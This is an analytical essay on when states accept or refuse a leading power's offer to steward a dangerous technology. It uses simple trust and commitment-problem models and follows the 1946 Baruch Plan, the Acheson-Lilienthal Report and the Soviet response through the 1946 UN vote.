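# Why offers by a leading power to steward a dangerous technology were accepted or refused, from the Baruch Plan to frontier AI

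## What a stewardship offer asks of other states

A stewardship offer is a proposal by the leader in a dangerous technology to manage that technology for others, by sharing it, policing its misuse or putting it under common control. The leader is a state with a monopoly or a clear lead; in artificial intelligence (AI) it may also be a company. The United States made the first major offer in 1946, when no other country had the atomic bomb. Its Baruch Plan proposed to hand the dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international authority. More nuclear offers followed over the next decades, including the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and since 2022 the leaders in AI have begun to make offers too. A state that receives an offer is a recipient. Some recipients are also rivals, which are able and willing to build the technology themselves and usually have the most to give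 up.

### Three kinds of offer

Under common ownership, an international body owns or runs the dangerous plants, and every country, including the leader, gives up national control of them. A rival has to drop its own programme and the leader has to give up its advantage at some point, and it matters a great deal which of them goes first.

Sharing under inspection leaves ownership with states. The leader supplies equipment, material and know-how, and the recipient promises to use them only for peaceful purposes and lets inspectors in. In the nuclear field, safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection meant to detect diversion of material to weapons. The leader can keep its own weapons under such a deal, so the duties are unequal unless it accepts comparable ones, which is called reciprocity here.

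The third kind combines denial with conditional supply. The leader refuses to export the most sensitive equipment, often together with other exporters in a supplier group, and sells what that equipment makes to customers who accept its terms. For instance, a country might get reactor fuel but no plant for making it, so it has electricity but depends on the seller's goodwill for as long as the reactor runs. Actual offers often mix the three kinds.

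All the nuclear offers depend on the fact that reactors and bombs both need fissile material, enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the fissile isotope, uranium-235. An enrichment plant raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for a typical bomb, and the same machines can do both. Plutonium comes from the reactor itself, which turns some of the remaining uranium into plutonium as it runs. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. So a country that buys its fuel and sends the spent fuel away is much further from a bomb than one with its own enrichment or reprocessing plant. These plants are also a good target for control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that they are typically large and few,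 and that they produce material slowly and in ways that are hard to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon, by contrast, is a small, quick job that a government can pass off as testing of conventional explosives.

### A simple rule for accepting

A government that receives an offer is deciding whether to take a bet. Let *q* be the chance, in its own judgement, that the leader will keep its word. Let *B* be the recipient's payoff if the leader does, *L* its payoff if the leader does not, and *A* its payoff from going alone. The recipient should accept if

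*qB* + (1 − *q*)*L* > *A*

and rearranging gives the least trust that will do:

*q* = (*A* − *L*) / (*B* − *L*)

The payoffs in the table are invented, purely to show how the rule behaves.

| Situation | *B* | *L* | *A* | Least trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare promise | 10 | −10 | 4 | 0.70 |
| Insurance against betrayal | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| A poor alternative to accepting | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0.25 |

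The sociologist Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, reached an equivalent rule by thinking about bankers and farmers. Under his rule, it makes sense to trust someone when the odds that they are trustworthy exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. With the bare promise, the recipient could gain 6 over going alone or lose 14, so it needs odds better than 14 to 6, or a probability above 0.7.

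A leader can get a doubtful recipient to accept its offer either by raising the recipient's trust or by lowering the trust needed to accept. Verification, or checking whether a party is keeping its promises, raises *q* when the recipient can check the leader. Self-binding, in which the leader makes it impossible or against its own interests to break its promise later, also raises *q*.

Insurance reduces *L*. A recipient that may withdraw from the deal, or that has kept some capability of its own, can restart its programme after a betrayal and has lost only time. A third party can also provide insurance. Coleman describes a London merchant bank that arranged £200,000 for a shipowner within minutes by telexing a bank in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam bank would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it trusted the London bank, which would bear the loss if the shipowner defaulted. Similarly,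 a second fuel supplier with a firm obligation to step in would insure a country worried about being cut off.

But the leader also takes a risk, because the recipient might cheat, and the same enrichment plant that insures the recipient makes the leader nervous. Some of the hardest nuclear bargaining has been about this problem.

The value of the alternative, *A*, can fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the offer. A country may lack uranium or engineers, its allies may pressure it, or the leader may threaten to punish a refusal. If the recipient in the last row of the table puts the chance of the leader keeping its word at only 0.3, accepting is worth −4 and refusing −5, so it accepts even though it believes the leader will probably cheat. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the recipient found the offer credible. To tell whether it believed the offer or lacked a better choice,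 one needs separate evidence about *q* and *A*, beyond the outcome itself.

The rule is crude. Governments dislike risk, quarrel internally, and can make a counter-offer or wait. Waiting can be attractive if the recipient expects the leader's advantage to shrink.

### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

Judging *q* takes more than judging whether the leader is honest, as Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer. One reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides want fails because one of them would have an incentive to break it later. This can happen without greed or deceit, and in Fearon's models it happens even though the states understand each other's motives perfectly.

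The clearest case is a shift in power. Suppose one state's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ today and will rise to *p*₂ tomorrow. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is stronger it will demand more, and its neighbour knows this. With *c* for the neighbour's cost of fighting and *δ* (between 0 and 1) for the weight that both states give to the next period relative to this one, the neighbour does better to attack now whenever

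*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

Roughly, a neighbour has reason to go to war now when its coming decline is large relative to the cost of war. It fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future attack.

A similar problem arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Fearon's example is Finland in 1939, which refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would probably have liked to avoid. A state that gives up its own weapons programme in exchange for a leading power's promises faces the same risk. It loses bargaining power first and receives the benefits over many years, from a partner with less and less need to please it.

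Fearon adds a qualification that matters for the design of offers. In the territorial case, war results only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in military strength. If the parties can trade in small amounts, each can stop when the other does. Reactor fuel can be traded this way, but the first few bombs probably cannot. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things nobody can divide are also commitment problems, rather than a separate difficulty.

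### How a leader can make its word more credible

When a leading power's words alone don't persuade other states, it can send a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader ties its hands by ensuring that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for breaking. It sinks costs by paying up front, for instance by mobilising troops. A nuclear steward could tie its hands with a treaty commitment that its legislature would defend, and sink costs by filling a fuel store abroad before any state has signed.

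Most of this theory developed around threats. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied it to reassurance, which is closer to what a steward needs. He shows that costly signals can build trust if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. A gesture reassures when a state planning to cheat would have found it too risky to make. The laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly support the direction of the effects Kydd predicted, although laboratory players face different conditions from foreign ministry officials.

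Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that leaders mostly avoid binding themselves. On his reading of the Cold War, governments prefer flexible commitments because a binding one might draw them into a war they don't want. His evidence concerns promises to fight, and selling fuel to the wrong customer would do far less harm than nuclear war, so one might expect leaders to be more willing to bind themselves in a stewardship deal. Still, his argument is a good reason to read the exit clauses of any offer before its preamble.

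*After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) gives the more hopeful account. A state that emerges from a great war far stronger than the others can dominate them, abandon them, or try to turn its advantage into an order they will support. To win that support, it has to calm their fears of both domination and abandonment. Ikenberry argues that leading states increasingly did this through institutions after 1815, 1919 and, above all, 1945. Institutions limit what he calls the "returns to power", so the losers can accept a loss today because they know it will not be total or permanent. The openness of American politics also helped, since it let allies see how Washington made decisions and gave them some chance to influence them. In the acceptance rule, such institutions raise both *q* and *L*.

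Two things limit how far this applies to dangerous technology. First, Ikenberry's best case is the order among industrial democracies, and he argues that binding institutions hold better between democracies than between other states. A rival outside that group has less reason to feel reassured, though he credits Western institutions with making it easier for Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany inside NATO. Second, he observes that the United States tried to bind other states while keeping itself as unconstrained as possible, which is fairly close to Reiter's view.

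### What inspection costs the inspected

If states can verify each other's compliance, they don't need to trust each other. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to verification because of a transparency-security trade-off: inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets whose exposure weakens the inspected state.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. The first requirement is transparency. The state under inspection must find cheating unattractive, which it does when

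*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where *λ* is the chance that one round of secret effort produces the weapon, *G* is the gain from having it compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat stands to lose, where *S* is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and *τ* is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Better monitoring makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so it holds once *τ* reaches some minimum level.

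The second requirement, security, sets a maximum on how much inspectors can see. As they see more, the monitoring state learns more that would help it in a conflict, and past some point it would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum set by the first requirement is below this maximum. If inspection reveals nothing of military use, there is no maximum, and a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. On this account, arms control fails only when states also fear what inspectors would learn, so fear of cheating alone can't explain the failure.

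How much inspections would reveal about a state depends partly on the technology. A ban on producing fissile material requires visits to a few big plants, whereas a ban on turning the material into weapons could require searches of many military bases. A limit of a hundred bombs needs less scrutiny than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters far more when none are allowed. Inspections must also be more intrusive when civilian uses resemble military ones, and states don't want to restrict valuable civilian uses anyway (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). Finally, inspectors would reveal much more new information about a closed state than about one with a free press and privately owned power stations.

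Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. By their account, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but without full access nobody outside could be sure of that, and the doubt contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between transparency and security in great-power diplomacy between the world wars and in the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries. That figure covers all spending in those arms races, including any that the trade-off did not cause.

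Who inspects whom is crucial to a stewardship offer. Inspectors in the leader's facilities raise the recipient's *q*, while inspectors in the recipient's facilities reassure the leader but lower the recipient's payoff. If intrusive inspection cuts *B* from 10 to 7 in the bare-promise case, the trust required rises from 0.70 to about 0.82. A leader that demands more inspection and accepts none can therefore make its offer safer for itself but harder for the recipient to accept.

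### What counts as a yes, and how to learn the reason

States can accept an offer to different degrees. A government can vote for a plan in a United Nations body without committing itself to anything, and if it expects another state to block the plan, it can get credit for its support without having to follow through. Signing a treaty shows intent, and ratifying it makes it binding, but a signed treaty may never be ratified. The United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate voted it down in 1999. A state can also ratify a treaty and then not comply. Iraq was a party to the NPT throughout the 1980s while it hid the extent of its nuclear programme. The later stages demand more of a government, so they are generally better evidence of what it wanted, and it makes little sense to count a vote and a decade of compliance as the same kind of success.

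Motives are harder to establish than outcomes, and speeches are a poor guide to them. Fearon explains that states in a negotiation have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. In an appendix, he adds a round of talk, with no penalty for lying, to a bargaining game in which one state does not know how badly a war would hurt the other. In the equilibria he examines, where the first state does not randomise its demand, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, because the other state would say whatever earned it softer terms, however badly a war would hurt it. Public statements about stewardship have much the same weakness. A leader has every reason to present a self-serving plan as generous, and a government already developing a bomb has every reason to base its refusal on sovereignty.

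Cabinet minutes, cables and instructions to delegates are better evidence, because officials wrote them for colleagues who had to act on them. They can also correct what outsiders infer from behaviour. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Investigators on the ground showed that it was wrong, but only after the invasion. But officials also write to please superiors and to protect themselves, and governments choose which files to release. Most files from the past few decades are still closed, so for recent offers researchers have to rely more heavily on the more demanding forms of acceptance and on what governments did afterwards.

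## The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy

The American offer of 1946 grew out of proposals that scientists and officials had been making since before the first bomb exploded. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr prepared a memorandum for President Roosevelt that warned of a future arms race. He wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on common control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he gave no specifics on stages, verification or the disposal of weapons. Two months later Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, also saw a need to hurry because they thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*.

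Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, raised the question of international control with President Truman in a September 1945 memorandum. He wanted the United States, with British agreement, to approach the Soviet Union directly and offer to stop making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. He doubted that Soviet leaders would take seriously a proposal from a large group of small nations.

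Washington still chose the wider forum, the United Nations. On 15 November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share basic science with any country that reciprocated, but would withhold industrial knowledge until enforceable safeguards existed. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission that would work "by separate stages". Moscow accepted the stages in December, mainly in exchange for making the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where each of the five great powers had a veto. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946.

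### Why the authors gave up on inspection

Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. The committee gave the analysis to five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three business executives, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. They worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks, and the result became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

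In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946) concluded unanimously that the scheme most people then had in mind offered "no prospect of security". Under that scheme, every country could develop atomic energy, all would promise not to make bombs, and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Because the same plants can serve reactors and bombs, an inspector at a lawful plant would have to find out what its owner intended to do with the product.

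Inspection would take a lot of people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. Those inspectors would have to check individuals as well as meters and accounts, and know where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few able people would want such a job, and the consultants called the motive it offered "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency that only policed would also fall behind the science, and its staff could hardly search for a factory built on a principle they did not know.

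But their main objection was political. As long as countries ran dangerous plants themselves, each would suspect the others of planning to use theirs to make weapons, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

The consultants' worries about inspection only partly match the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. They feared that foreign inspectors would pry into industrial secrets and give offence, to Americans as much as to anyone, but said little about the military weaknesses that inspectors might uncover in a closed country. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, records that John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War, wondered in Acheson's committee whether the plan might open up Soviet society. Acheson answered that talks on atomic energy could not settle the basic quarrels between the United States and the Soviet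 Union.

### What the Authority would own and run

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would have a legal monopoly on every dangerous activity, so a government would break the rules by opening a uranium mine, whatever it said the uranium was for. An unauthorised mine would itself be a warning, "a 'red light' without more". The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits being confined to a few special geological settings. Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, which weakened the second assumption.

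Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. The Authority would therefore control the world's uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into fissile material. It would run the mines, refineries and enrichment plants, as well as the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it. It would also do all the research on atomic explosives, because it could not watch for new ways to build a bomb if it did not know about them.

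Countries and private companies would keep the rest: radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors, and some power stations. They would lease their fuel from the Authority, and the lease would give the Authority's engineers the right to enter their sites. The consultants hoped these engineers would inspect while giving useful advice. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might have to persuade an international court to grant it access. Only the control of raw materials would need systematic, large-scale inspection.

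A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not think a UN guard could stop it. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized its share, the others could do the same. They acknowledged that other countries would need this balance because, while every plant was in the United States, the rest of the world had to rely on American good intentions or start secret programmes.

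In the acceptance rule, the balance insures the recipient by raising *L*, its payoff if the leader breaks its word, because the recipient would already have plants within reach. But if the Authority collapsed, several countries would be close to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, warned in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that a government might produce a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

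### The trouble with denaturing

The line between safe and dangerous depended heavily on denaturing, which meant mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element to spoil it for bombs while leaving it usable in reactors. Isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot remove the added isotope. A government that wanted the bomb material back would need a separation plant like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though smaller.

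The consultants thought countries could safely run large power reactors under light supervision if the fuel was denatured. They estimated that a government diverting the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Even so, about half of all atomic power would have to come from the Authority's own dangerous reactors, because those would make the fuel for the safe ones.

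Newspapers exaggerated what denaturing could do, and within two weeks of publication the government had to correct the impression. Twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, explained in a Department of State release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A government that already had a hidden plant would need only months. They added that in some cases a denatured explosive would still explode, though much less effectively. They thought denaturing was useful but could not make the system safe by itself. Baruch told the United Nations in June that the public had "overestimated" it.

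Wu found that nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice by 1972, and Zaidi and Dafoe say it is not technically possible. Their claim is too strong for uranium, which can be denatured by dilution, because a country with low-enriched reactor fuel still needs an enrichment plant to make a bomb. It is about right for plutonium, since almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes from a reactor can be used in a weapon. Denaturing had justified leaving large reactors in national hands, so without it the Authority would have had to run many more plants itself or return to the intensive inspection that the consultants had hoped to avoid.

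### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman chose Baruch, who was 75, famous, and trusted in Congress. Many members of Congress feared that the government would give away the secret of the bomb. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report that was already public, and he staffed his delegation with bankers and a mining engineer. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue working under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him.

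Baruch's best-known change to the consultants' plan was to add punishment for violators. The consultants had left out enforcement because they considered it a political matter beyond their brief. In his speech of 14 June, Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without permission and seizing the Authority's property. He proposed that no great power be able to use its veto to escape punishment.

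Baruch softened the rule on ownership as well as changing enforcement, though the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as his one major change. Mining companies had lobbied him against an international owner, and his deputy John Hancock argued that countries would refuse to hand over mines where uranium was only a by-product. Baruch's plan therefore gave the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, with the form of control varying from one deposit to another. This undid some of the consultants' best work, because the discovery of a mine is a clear warning only if no country may run one. Once there are licensed national mines, inspectors must again judge whether a lawful business is cheating.

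Baruch was more definite about American disarmament than the consultants were, though he gave no date. Acheson had said only, in his covering letter, that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage. Baruch proposed that manufacture stop and the existing bombs be disposed of under the treaty once the countries had agreed on an adequate control system, put it into "effective operation" and fixed the punishments for violations.

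### Who would give up what, and when

Neither text contains a timetable. The table sets out the order of transfer in Acheson's letter, with the details that the consultants supplied.

| Step | What the United States gives up | What other countries give up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on a charter | Theoretical information needed to understand the plan | Nothing yet |
| The Authority starts work | Most remaining scientific knowledge; control of its uranium and thorium | Control of their uranium and thorium; entry for survey teams |
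| The Authority takes over production | Industrial know-how; the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any production plants of their own |
| The Authority takes over explosives | The Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the design of the bomb and the bombs | Any weapons research of their own |

The early disclosures were a real but small concession. Acheson's committee estimated that they might save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. Only the second step had a fixed place in the sequence, because the Authority could do nothing without control of raw materials. The consultants left the order and timing of the later transfers to negotiation.

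They also left open who would decide that a stage was complete. They suggested that the charter might fix a number of years for some steps, or require the Authority to certify that it had raw materials under control before going further. Baruch said that the charter should specify the stages or provide some other means of moving between them. In its first report, at the end of 1946, the UN commission proposed that it should supervise the transition itself and decide when each stage had ended. That would do little to reassure a country that doubted the commission's impartiality.

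### The quarrel over the veto

Baruch wanted to remove the veto mostly because it could cause delay. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could block a penalty, even one against itself. Perhaps a year or less would pass between a seizure and a finished weapon, so the Security Council would not have time for a long argument. "The bomb does not wait upon debate", he told the commission. He also thought the public had lost faith in treaties that had no means of enforcement. In private he regarded the consultants' plan as merely a warning device, and he wanted Americans to know how little protection a warning would give.

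Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed Baruch. Lilienthal granted that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. In his memoirs Acheson wrote that only the United States could have punished the Soviet Union swiftly, so Moscow would see the punishment clause as a threat of war with UN backing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, told Truman in July 1946 that the veto was irrelevant, because if a major power broke the treaty the other signatories would be free to act, even by going to war. The columnist Walter Lippmann similarly argued that a great power would not submit to punishment because it had lost a vote, and that its opponents could fight it without holding one.

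Baruch's legal argument was stronger than his critics acknowledged. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and secretly making plutonium is not an armed attack. Without a ruling from the Security Council, countries that bombed a violator's plants would have been on weak legal ground. But the bombing would still have been war even with a ruling, and two of the most senior American officers, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, doubted that sanctions would work or that other countries would accept them. On balance the critics were right, because the clause added little to what the United States could already do and gave the Soviet Union, which insisted on keeping its veto, an easy reason to object.

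Formally, the United States was giving up the same veto as the Soviet Union. American negotiators had backed the veto in 1945 because Congress would never have let other countries order American forces into action. But in 1946 the United States could expect to be in the majority on most votes, so it risked much less than the Soviet Union by giving up its veto.

### How credible was the offer on paper?

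Once the plan was in full operation, no country, including the United States, would legally have owned bombs, fissile material or the plants to make it. A government with a monopoly has seldom proposed anything so generous, and proposals for AI still borrow from the plan.

The transition was much less equal. One of the consultants' tests for a plan was that the United States should still be relatively secure if it failed. They assured American readers, in a passage Soviet readers could also see, that if the effort collapsed halfway, "the United States will at all times be in a favorable position". Other countries would open their territory to geologists and give up control of their uranium while the American bombs and factories stayed where they were. If the United States then withdrew, it would still have its bombs and would know where everyone else's uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this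 a "hidden U.S. veto". They attribute the early uranium survey to Baruch, although the consultants had already made raw materials the Authority's first job.

Verification was lopsided in the same way. The consultants suggested that the Authority might begin keeping accounts of the American production plants in its earliest days, which would have given other countries a first look at American output, but Baruch did not repeat the suggestion. Neither text included a way to check that the United States had declared all its bombs.

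The offer was weakest in binding the United States itself. Baruch offered no date for the end of bomb-making, no reduction in advance and no penalty for American delay. His promise depended on an "adequate" system becoming "fully effective" and on American constitutional processes, which meant the Senate could still refuse. A government planning to stall could have made the same speech just as easily, so by Kydd's standard it offered little reassurance.

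The Americans had a serious reason for this caution. The U.S. Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept its large armies. Bush warned that the United States would be the weaker side if it surrendered the bomb in one step. Any order of steps would have left some country vulnerable, and the Americans wrote one in which they would be the last to become so.

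### Policymaking in Washington

Zaidi and Dafoe describe American policy in these years as "muddling through", with people backing the same plan for different reasons, so its terms did not reflect one clear strategy. Byrnes, for example, had taken a hard line but came to support cooperation after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate with Moscow.

The stages show the same confusion. The consultants did not want to write about them, because they thought a published schedule would imply distrust of other countries. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wanted the stages as explicit as possible, to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Bush also wanted them clearly defined, but apparently to convince other countries that the United States would give up its monopoly. The consultants finally wrote a section vague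 enough for all of them to sign, and it served neither purpose very well.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in July 1946, an approved international agreement would override any conflicting part of the law. But the act also forbade the exchange of industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. That month Truman wrote to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm.

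Officials also disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last. Bush and Conant expected a Soviet bomb in three or four years, while Groves thought twenty more likely. Byrnes had the impression that Soviet scientists knew very little. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Washington refused to give up its arsenal early, though Zaidi and Dafoe put it at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, the year after Baruch's speech.

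## Why the Soviet Union refused while ten states voted yes, 1946 to 1949

Five days after Baruch's speech, on 19 June 1946, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a rival plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's twelve members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. Only Poland sided with the Soviet Union. The other nine leaned towards the United States, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?*, a 1986 memoir by Goldschmidt, who had been the French delegation's scientific adviser.

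### Ban first, inspect later

*The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov 1986), an official Soviet collection, prints Gromyko's short draft treaty in full. Its parties would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators. All five great powers had to ratify the treaty, so the United States could have blocked it by not ratifying. The draft did not provide for inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Gromyko also wanted two UN committees, one to organise the exchange of atomic information and one to see that states kept the agreement. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

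| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Disposal of American bombs | Once a control system is working; no date | Within three months |
| International control | First, starting with raw materials | Later, with few details |
| Punishment | By the Security Council, with no veto | By each government, under its own laws |
| Who takes the first risk | The Soviet Union | The United States |

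This was an unusually pure commitment problem. Under Baruch's sequence the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the American bombs still existed, and under Gromyko's the United States would have destroyed its bombs while Soviet territory was still closed. Neither government could be sure that if it went first, the other would follow. Goldschmidt explains that the order mattered so much because the United States relied on the bomb to offset Soviet divisions in Europe, while the Soviet Union relied on secrecy about the location of its factories and bases to protect it from an American atomic attack.

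Goldschmidt slightly overstates the case when he calls the Soviet draft tantamount to one-sided American disarmament. By his figure, the United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946, and the draft did not close the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Washington could therefore have rebuilt its arsenal before any other country had one, but it would have had no way of knowing when it needed to.

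Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow proposed the plan as propaganda, not expecting anyone to accept it, and perhaps also to learn more about the American programme. Gromyko defended it as the practical option. In late July, according to a newspaper report headed *Soviet's Proposal*, he told a committee of the commission that continued production of atomic weapons was incompatible with the principle of using atomic energy only for peace.

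### What Molotov and Stalin wrote to each other

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces secret cables from Stalin's personal files, most from the last three months of 1946. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was at the United Nations in New York, and Stalin was in Sochi on the Black Sea.

The cables are mostly about how the Soviet position looked. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, one of the delegation's scientific advisers, had been the first to worry about this. On 12 October he wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, complaining that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought its position was weak because the delegation appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification and control.

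Molotov's speech on 29 October did little to fix this. Two days earlier, in *Cable Nos. 97-98* (1946), he had asked Stalin to approve a four-point proposal for general arms reduction. It made a ban on atomic weapons the top priority and did not mention inspection. In the speech, recorded in the United Nations' *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946), Molotov accused the United States of trying to protect its monopoly "in a veiled form". He said the monopoly would not last because "science and scientists cannot be shut up in a box". He warned that a country that used atomic bombs might face "atomic bombs and something else from the other side".

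He also defended the veto, arguing that without it a group of states led by the strongest power could outvote everyone else. This was a fair description of the commission Gromyko faced. Molotov said that only a ban would create suitable conditions for discussing control.

The day before, Stalin had told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. TIME's *United Nations Sweet Sour* reported that people noticed the difference and that Molotov had to issue a statement denying it.

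The Soviet leaders then changed the proposal. On 7 November, Molotov told Stalin in *Cable No. 198* (1946) that American delegates and newspapers were "bombarding" the Soviet plans for saying nothing about control. He suggested adding a fifth point to set up permanent international control within the Security Council's system, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later in *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946). He wrote that inspection of an atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that inspection of cuts in ordinary forces should stop once states had made the cuts, because after that it was "not to our advantage". He would have preferred to borrow the Americans' own wording on inspection and call the result a Russian-American proposal.

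Stalin's remark about constant atomic inspection deserves some weight because he wrote it in secret to his own foreign minister. It also fits the transparency-security trade-off, since inspectors of ordinary forces would have seen the army that was his main counterweight to the bomb. But Molotov gave American criticism as his reason for the new point, and he admitted that the details would have to come later. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Stalin as firmly against foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and approving a sentence for use in New York did not test that opposition.

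The later cables are just as tactical. In late November Molotov sent revised wording in *Cable Nos. 423-424* (1946), and Stalin approved it. According to the archive's summary of the reply, Stalin added that the delegation shouldn't highlight the temporary nature of inspection for ordinary arms. On 3 December, in *Incoming Cable No. 2209* (1946), he told Molotov to accept an American draft on arms reduction as a basis for talks. He advised against adding a deadline for states to report their armed forces, because the move was "too transparent" and would fail, and it was "not worth granting the partners an easy victory".

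This flexibility got results on paper when UN delegates unanimously backed an arms-reduction resolution on 14 December that included most of Molotov's wording. But a week earlier the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) had cabled home that Molotov's deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, seemed to have instructions to concede nothing. Vyshinsky kept repeating that the control commissions would work under rules drawn up by the Security Council, and Moscow could veto those rules.

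### What the ten votes were worth

Baruch wanted to force the Soviet Union to take a clear position, so he insisted that the commission vote on a report containing the principles of his plan. On 30 December 1946 ten members voted for it, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote took place in the commission, where no state had a veto, and not in the Security Council, as Zaidi and Dafoe state. Moscow did not need to block the report there because it could block any action later.

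The ten yes votes came from the United States, which made the offer, and nine recipients: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico and the Netherlands. The nine risked very little. In *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), Gromyko sent Moscow the text that Baruch had proposed for the report, under which the control system would come into force only when every state whose participation was necessary had ratified the treaty. Nobody doubted that the Soviet Union was one of these states, so a government could vote yes knowing that it would probably never have to hand over a mine or admit an inspector.

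Some of the support also came early, when the commission's experts had hardly started work. In June 1946 the American ambassador in Moscow was already passing on reports that other delegates had announced their governments' approval of Baruch's proposals (Smith, 1946). Such endorsements reflected confidence in the United States, or a wish to stay on good terms with it, more than a judgement on the plan's details.

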